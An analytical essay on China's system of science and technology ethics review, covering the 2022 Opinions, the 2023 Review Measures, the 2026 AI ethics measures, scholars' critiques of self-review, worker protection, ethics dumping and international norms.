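Zhao Jingwu, a legal scholar at Beihang University in Beijing, argues in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* (2025) that ethics review in China has become a hollow formality and does not control the risks of AI well. He traces this to confusion about the purpose of review, which leaves its scope, standards and procedures vague. Because ethics review rests on social norms that nobody can enforce like law, he regards it as a judgement of whether an innovation is reasonable.

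From this he concludes that the state should require a review committee only for research involving sensitive fields. He would separate these committees from general ethics committees. The Opinions blur the two by putting "review" in brackets in the committee's name. Officials would then use the review's result and a security risk assessment to decide what measures to take. For AI, review would cover new uses of the technology, work with unusually serious ethical risks, and the activities of dominant "gatekeeper" companies.

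The 13 undersized company committees fit Zhao's diagnosis, since a committee below the minimum size may exist mainly on paper. His remedy is a modest change if both conditions in the Chinese text must hold, because the Opinions then already require committees only for sensitive research. He mainly adds a clearer account of what review is for and when AI needs it. Narrower duties would let scarce reviewers concentrate on difficult cases, but they wouldn't help the surveyed biomedical companies much, because many of those probably work in sensitive areas.

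### Safeguards, and the case for review close to the research

The Opinions contain several checks on self-review. Institutions must enable committees to work independently, and ministries and local governments must supervise them. Government funders must monitor ethics from the call for proposals to the final assessment. Scientists must report violations they discover, and under the 2023 Review Measures anyone may complain to the institution or its supervisors. Committee members must also withdraw from cases where they have a conflict of interest.

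There are good reasons to keep the first review inside the institution. A hospital committee can ask the radiologists how they will use a cancer model, look at the actual consent process and review the project again when something changes. A ministry in Beijing could not do this for every project in the country. Li and Liu argue that ethical risks differ by technology and setting, which also supports local review, although they do not use the argument to defend self-review. Pan and Yang hold that scientists have a responsibility in ethics governance that no one else can take on. Zhao and Xie want the law to intervene only moderately, by organising ethical deliberation and regulating how society governs itself.

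These reasons are convincing for a hospital with an experienced committee, but much weaker for a company whose three reviewers all report to the head of product development. Such a company would do better to use an outside committee, which the Opinions provide for by allowing commissioned review and proposing regional review centres.

A hospital committee's individual decisions get little routine scrutiny, because expert re-review covers only projects on the high-risk list. If the cancer model only advises radiologists and has no foreign partner, outside experts may never examine the committee's decision unless someone complains or an inspector selects the file. The committee's own external members are then the main independent check, and the 2023 Review Measures do not specify how many there must be.

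## What Li argued still had to be built, and what has been built since

Li called for more than better ethics committees, both in the interview he gave after the Opinions appeared in March 2022 and in the two articles he co-wrote in 2024.

| What Li asked for | Source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| International standards and conventions, and trust between countries | China News Service interview | Risks cross borders, and research that strict countries forbid can move to lax ones |
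| Agile governance joined with prevention | Li and Liu, May 2024 | New technologies disrupt society deeply, and nobody can predict how |
| Stronger review by cross-disciplinary committees | Li and Liu | Problems need expert knowledge and differ from one setting to another |
| More research, including social experiments | Li and Liu | Evidence makes governance more precise |
| Ethics education | Li and Liu | The problems reach every part of life |
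| Public literacy in ethics | Wang and colleagues, 2024 | People need it to take part in decisions, and wide gaps make shared rules harder |
| Protection of workers from exploitation | Wang and colleagues | Algorithms that assign and time tasks weaken workers' bargaining power |
| Fairer sharing of gains | Wang and colleagues | Low-skilled workers lose jobs while a few data-rich companies take most of the profit |
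| Sound values | Wang and colleagues | Material progress can unsettle moral judgement |
| Less environmental harm | Wang and colleagues | Some damage is irreversible, and the public won't support technology that ignores it |
| Global governance | Wang and colleagues | Countries differ in culture and law but share some basic values |

Wang and colleagues derive their six items from the Communist Party's account of "Chinese-style modernisation", whose features include a huge population and common prosperity. This makes the list broad and some of it hard to test. They support the item on values with their own survey, in which 56.47% of respondents thought technology had changed people's judgement of good and bad. The figure doesn't measure whether those judgements became better or worse.

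Much of Li's agenda was already government policy. The Opinions had called for agile governance, stronger review, research and ethics teaching, so later progress on these points is not evidence that officials followed Li. Both the 2023 Review Measures and the 2026 AI Measures cite the Opinions and the Science and Technology Progress Law as their basis. Li's two 2024 articles do not mention the Review Measures, which had come out in September 2023, and both predate the AI Measures.

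### The 2023 Review Measures

Earlier Chinese rules on ethics review dealt mostly with medical and biological research on people. The 2023 Review Measures, in force since 1 December 2023, cover four kinds of work:

- research on people, including their biological samples and personal data
- research on laboratory animals
- research that involves neither but may pose ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development
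- any other work for which laws or state rules require review

The third category is the main extension. A team that wanted to release an engineered microbe into a lake would probably need approval, even if the work involved no human participants or laboratory animals.

A committee must have at least seven members, including a mix of experts and both men and women. In ethnic autonomous areas it needs someone who knows local conditions. Members serve for up to five years and may serve again. The institution must register the committee on a national platform within 30 days of forming it and report on its work every year.

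The voting rule is looser than in medicine. A meeting needs only five members, provided they represent the required categories, and two-thirds of those present must agree. A committee of 15 could therefore approve a project with four votes, while the medical rules of the same year would require eight. Zhou, Sun and Zhou explain the looser rule as a concession to new and small committees outside medicine. The rule makes review more practical for a software company, but it also lets a few members decide for a large committee.

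Seven activities require expert re-review. Three are the AI categories already described, and the other four are in life science and medicine:

- synthesising new species with a major effect on health, values or the environment
- putting human stem cells into animal embryos or fetuses and growing them into individuals in an animal's womb
- basic research that changes the genetic material of human reproductive cells, fertilised eggs or embryos before implantation
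- clinical trials of brain implants for neurological or psychiatric illness

The outside panel judges whether the committee's preliminary opinion is lawful and reasonable. It must take account of China's technological needs and stage of development, which gives the panel a reason to be lenient with work the state considers important.

Zhou and colleagues think finding the projects is a more basic difficulty. They consider it unrealistic to rely on researchers and institutions to report themselves, because some will avoid review on purpose and others will miss deadlines through poor management. Relying on self-reporting is a serious weakness because the institution's own committee decides whether a project is on the list. Zhou and colleagues suggest regional committees for small institutes and stricter confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules for the experts. Sichuan had already begun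 recruiting a provincial pool of reviewers.

### What the 2026 AI Measures add

The 2026 AI Measures expand the 2023 Review Measures' one paragraph on data and algorithms into a full procedure. According to Geopolitechs' translation, applicants must explain how their algorithm works, where the data come from, how they will test the system and who is likely to use it. Reviewers then examine wellbeing, fairness, control, transparency, accountability and privacy. They check, for example, whether a model withstands interference and extreme conditions, and whether an investigator can use logs to trace a fault to a particular stage of development.

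The rules apply to AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks. Besides reviewing projects, the new service centres offer training and advice. The government also promises testing, certification and risk monitoring, with extra support for small companies. Yao (2026), in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*, says these services should remedy AI companies' lack of technical means, complete standards and professional tools for ethics governance. Given how few companies in the 2024 survey had a committee, outside services may help more than another instruction to form one.

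SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, compares the three AI categories that need expert re-review with the EU's AI Act in *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*. The EU sorts systems into formal risk classes, while the Chinese categories only trigger an additional review.

A system may be exempt from expert re-review if it already goes through registration, filing or approval that includes ethical requirements. Public-facing algorithms able to mobilise opinion must already be filed with the internet regulator, so the exemption could remove many systems from the second category. How many depends on whether officials accept that filing as a real check on ethics.

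The industry ministry (MIIT) had published a draft for comment in August 2025, MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025). The English translations of the draft and the final text differ on several points:

| Subject | August 2025 draft | April 2026 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Eight, including intellectual property and accountability | Seven; those two go, and privacy and security come in |
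| Who must form a committee | Institutions with the "necessary prerequisites" | Institutions that meet the conditions in the 2023 Review Measures |
| Risk assessment | Intended use, misuse and abuse | Expected application |
| Points for review | Five | Six, with privacy now separate |
| Service centres | No ban on reviewing and re-reviewing the same project | Explicit ban |
| Issuing bodies | Eleven | Ten; education joins, while culture and the financial regulator leave |

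The final committee rule is better than the draft's because it ties the duty to the kind of research. Under the draft, an institution could have avoided the duty by being too poorly equipped to carry it out. The ban on double review also removes an obvious conflict of interest. But applicants no longer have an express duty to assess misuse and abuse. That is a loss for a technology whose worst effects may come from people its developers never intended to serve. A committee can still ask about misuse, since the Opinions include it among the risks to prevent.

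### Has review become more agile and more expert?

Li and Liu wanted developers to practise "value-sensitive design", which means building values such as privacy into a product from the start, and to keep reassessing its risks. The 2026 AI Measures partly address this. Developers must submit a risk assessment and an emergency plan before they begin, and reviewers ask about continuous monitoring. A committee may check an ordinary project only once a year, though, and a company can change its model many times between checks. The company must report changes in risk, but it is the first to judge whether the risk has changed.

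The rules now require the mix of disciplines that Li and Liu recommended, but competent review has been harder to secure. Zhou and colleagues wrote in 2024 that some committees just stamped applications because grant deadlines left no time for proper review. Two years later, Liu Junrong, who heads a research institute at Guangzhou Medical University, still described reviewers' ability as uneven (Zhang 2026, in *AI与伦理*). He recommended hiring independent advisers when nobody on a committee understands a technology such as brain implants. He also warned that "ethics first" remains hard to put into practice, because researchers still have to follow the approved plan after the committee has finished.

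New ethics committees are still adopting their rules. The Suzhou institute of the University of Science and Technology of China issued its committee's charter in April 2026. The charter covers AI and big data as well as biomedical and animal research. This is only one example, but it shows the Opinions and the 2023 Review Measures shaping an institution's own rules.

### Research, teaching and a national society

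In November 2022 the China Association for Science and Technology and Fudan University founded an institute for technology ethics. Fudan's page on the institute describes a digital ethics laboratory, a journal and a master's programme in applied ethics. The institute is the kind of open research platform that Li and Liu later recommended.

They also wanted social experiments but did not propose a design. A city might, for example, introduce an AI triage system in some clinics, keep the old procedure in others, and compare waiting times, errors and complaints. In 2021 the internet regulator and other departments had named about ninety sites for experiments in "intelligent social governance", so the method was not new in China. The 2026 AI Measures encourage companies and universities to explore risk assessment in particular settings, but don't require an experiment before approval.

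Ethics teaching began on a larger scale on 22 March 2022, two days after the Opinions appeared, when universities launched a national programme at Tsinghua. Progress since then looks uneven. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found no common ethics course for all disciplines and judged existing teaching poor. In Guangming Online's *守卫伦理底线 护航医学创新* (2026), Chen Lei, a vice-dean of Sichuan University's West China medical school, described the school's ethics training for postgraduates but saw much room to train more specialists. In *以科技伦理守住AI时代育人底线* (2026), Leng, vice-president of Jinggangshan University, wrote that universities still needed to include ethical judgement in degree plans and thesis assessment.

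Wang and colleagues had no direct measure of public literacy, so progress is difficult to judge. They relied on two related figures: 14.14% of citizens met the official standard for scientific literacy in 2023, and the average score in a digital literacy survey published in 2021 was 43.6 out of 100. These are imperfect substitutes, because a person can understand radiation or use a smartphone without being able to judge whether a medical trial is fair.

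The Opinions also called for a national society for science and technology ethics. The China Association for Science and Technology announced the society's registration four years and eight months later, on 27 November 2026, and the founding meeting opened at Fudan the same day. A preparatory version of the society had already hosted a forum there, according to Fudan University's *Ethics for an Intelligent Future* (2025). Some provinces set up their own associations earlier. Jiangxi inaugurated one in December 2024 (Chen and You, *Jiangxi Provincial Science and Technology Ethics Association Inaugurated in Nanchang*, 2025).

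Mei Hong, a computer scientist at Peking University, is the national society's first president. The association supervises it, and Fudan houses its secretariat. According to *China Science Daily*, the society will do research and give advice on standards, policy and legislation, and take part in international rule-making. Its most useful work may be on standards, since both the 2023 and 2026 measures allow scientific societies to write detailed guidelines for their fields. Xinhua's Chinese report and the coverage in *Science and Technology Daily* do not mention Li, but neither lists all the officers, so he could still hold a post.

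### Workers, unequal gains and the environment

Wang and colleagues use food delivery to explain how companies can exploit workers through technology. A platform's algorithm assigns orders, times each stage of a delivery and monitors the courier. This leaves the courier with less freedom and bargaining power, and lets the company demand more work in the same time.

The 2026 AI Measures touch on this problem by requiring reviewers to check whether developers have taken steps to prevent "algorithmic exploitation", but they don't define the term. According to Geopolitechs' commentary, the measures mandate audits and human override functions for ride-hailing and delivery platforms, but its own translation contains no such provision. Reviewers must also check whether "users" can intervene in a system, but it is unclear whether couriers count as users.

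China's older regulations on recommendation algorithms are more specific. Since March 2022, they have required platforms that schedule work to protect workers' pay and rest. The new review question gives a committee grounds to object to a harmful dispatch system, but it is weak evidence that couriers' conditions have improved. To find out whether the rules have helped, researchers would need data on couriers' hours, earnings and accidents before and after.

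Ethics review is even less suited to sharing economic gains. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 40.33% of respondents feared that technology would cause unemployment, and the same share feared greater inequality. A committee can check whether a hiring algorithm treats applicants fairly, but it could approve a warehouse robot that discriminates against nobody and still puts 200 packers out of work. Taxes, wages and retraining matter more here, and a committee doesn't control them.

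Wang and colleagues also propose using technology to spread benefits through remote surgery, online lessons and online shops. They note that women made up 49.2% of entrepreneurs on Alibaba's platforms in 2018. Without a comparison with offline businesses, this figure does not show that the platforms gave women new opportunities. In medicine, Zhang Daqing of Peking University warns in Zhang's article that older people and others with poor digital skills still struggle to benefit from AI and have little say in its rules.

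Environmental protection now has a firmer place in ethics review. The 2023 Review Measures cover ecological risks even when a project involves no people or laboratory animals, and they require expert re-review for new species with major environmental effects. The 2026 AI Measures also cover environmental risks. But their six review points include no specific question about a model's use of electricity or water, so a committee has to raise this under the general heading of sustainable development.

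### From ethics norms to law

Wang and colleagues asked how China could strengthen legal supervision and enforcement. Parliament has acted on particular dangers. Since March 2021, before the Opinions were issued, implanting gene-edited or cloned human embryos has been a crime in serious cases. In October 2025 legislators amended the Cybersecurity Law to include AI, which SESEC interprets as a call for more concrete ways to ensure that AI is used ethically.

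The detailed duties are still in the 2023 and 2026 measures, which rank below statutes, so legislation has advanced less than procedure. A company can find detailed instructions for applying for AI ethics review, but it has to look through several general laws to learn what might happen if it doesn't apply.

### Ethics dumping and international agreement

Li described ethics dumping to China News Service as research moving from countries with developed ethics systems to countries with weak norms. Wang and colleagues define it more narrowly, as researchers doing work abroad that would be forbidden or controversial in their home country. Their examples include foreign research on the genomes of southern Africa's San people and on blood samples from villagers in Anhui province.

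They also include the case of He Jiankui's gene-edited babies. He Jiankui was a Chinese scientist working in China, so the case fits their definition only through foreign collaborators, such as his former doctoral supervisor in the United States, whom reporters linked to the project. The main failure was domestic, and stricter controls on foreign researchers would not have detected a forged Chinese approval.

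The article's evidence on the scale of ethics dumping is thin. Of 65,991 studies on a US register of clinical trials, 64% took place only outside the United States and 31% only inside it. But "outside" includes countries with strict rules, such as Germany and Japan, and companies also run trials abroad to find patients or cut costs. In a Mexican survey, 43.48% of respondents considered ethics dumping common. The survey measured opinion, and that percentage could come from a sample as small as 69 people.

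China's main safeguard, the review of joint projects in every partner's country, works only if the partners declare the project. It does less about research that Chinese organisations send abroad. The 2026 AI Measures cover only activities within China, so a company could test a risky system entirely overseas without falling under them. Li's interview and Wang and colleagues' article do not discuss China as a possible source of ethics dumping, a significant omission given how much technology China now funds and exports.

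The interview and the article also differ in tone. Li told China News Service that countries should abandon narrow protectionism and nationalism and build trust through consultation. In the article, Wang, Li and their colleagues link ethics dumping to China's scientific self-reliance and warn that "foreign forces" could exploit gaps in its supervision. Countries can check foreign projects carefully and still cooperate, but suspicion of foreigners makes trust harder to build.

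On international norms, Wang and colleagues point to UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Twenty-four experts drafted it, and 193 member states negotiated for more than 100 hours. Chinese experts took part. China published its own Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Neither document is binding. The 2026 AI Measures support work on international standards, and SESEC expects China to become more active in setting them.

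Li wanted conventions as well, and binding agreements already exist for parts of the field. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine prohibits deliberate changes to the genes that people pass on, and its convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. China did not help negotiate either. Both are much narrower than the general agreement on ethics governance that Li proposed, and neither would by itself stop a company from moving a forbidden experiment to a country that hasn't joined.
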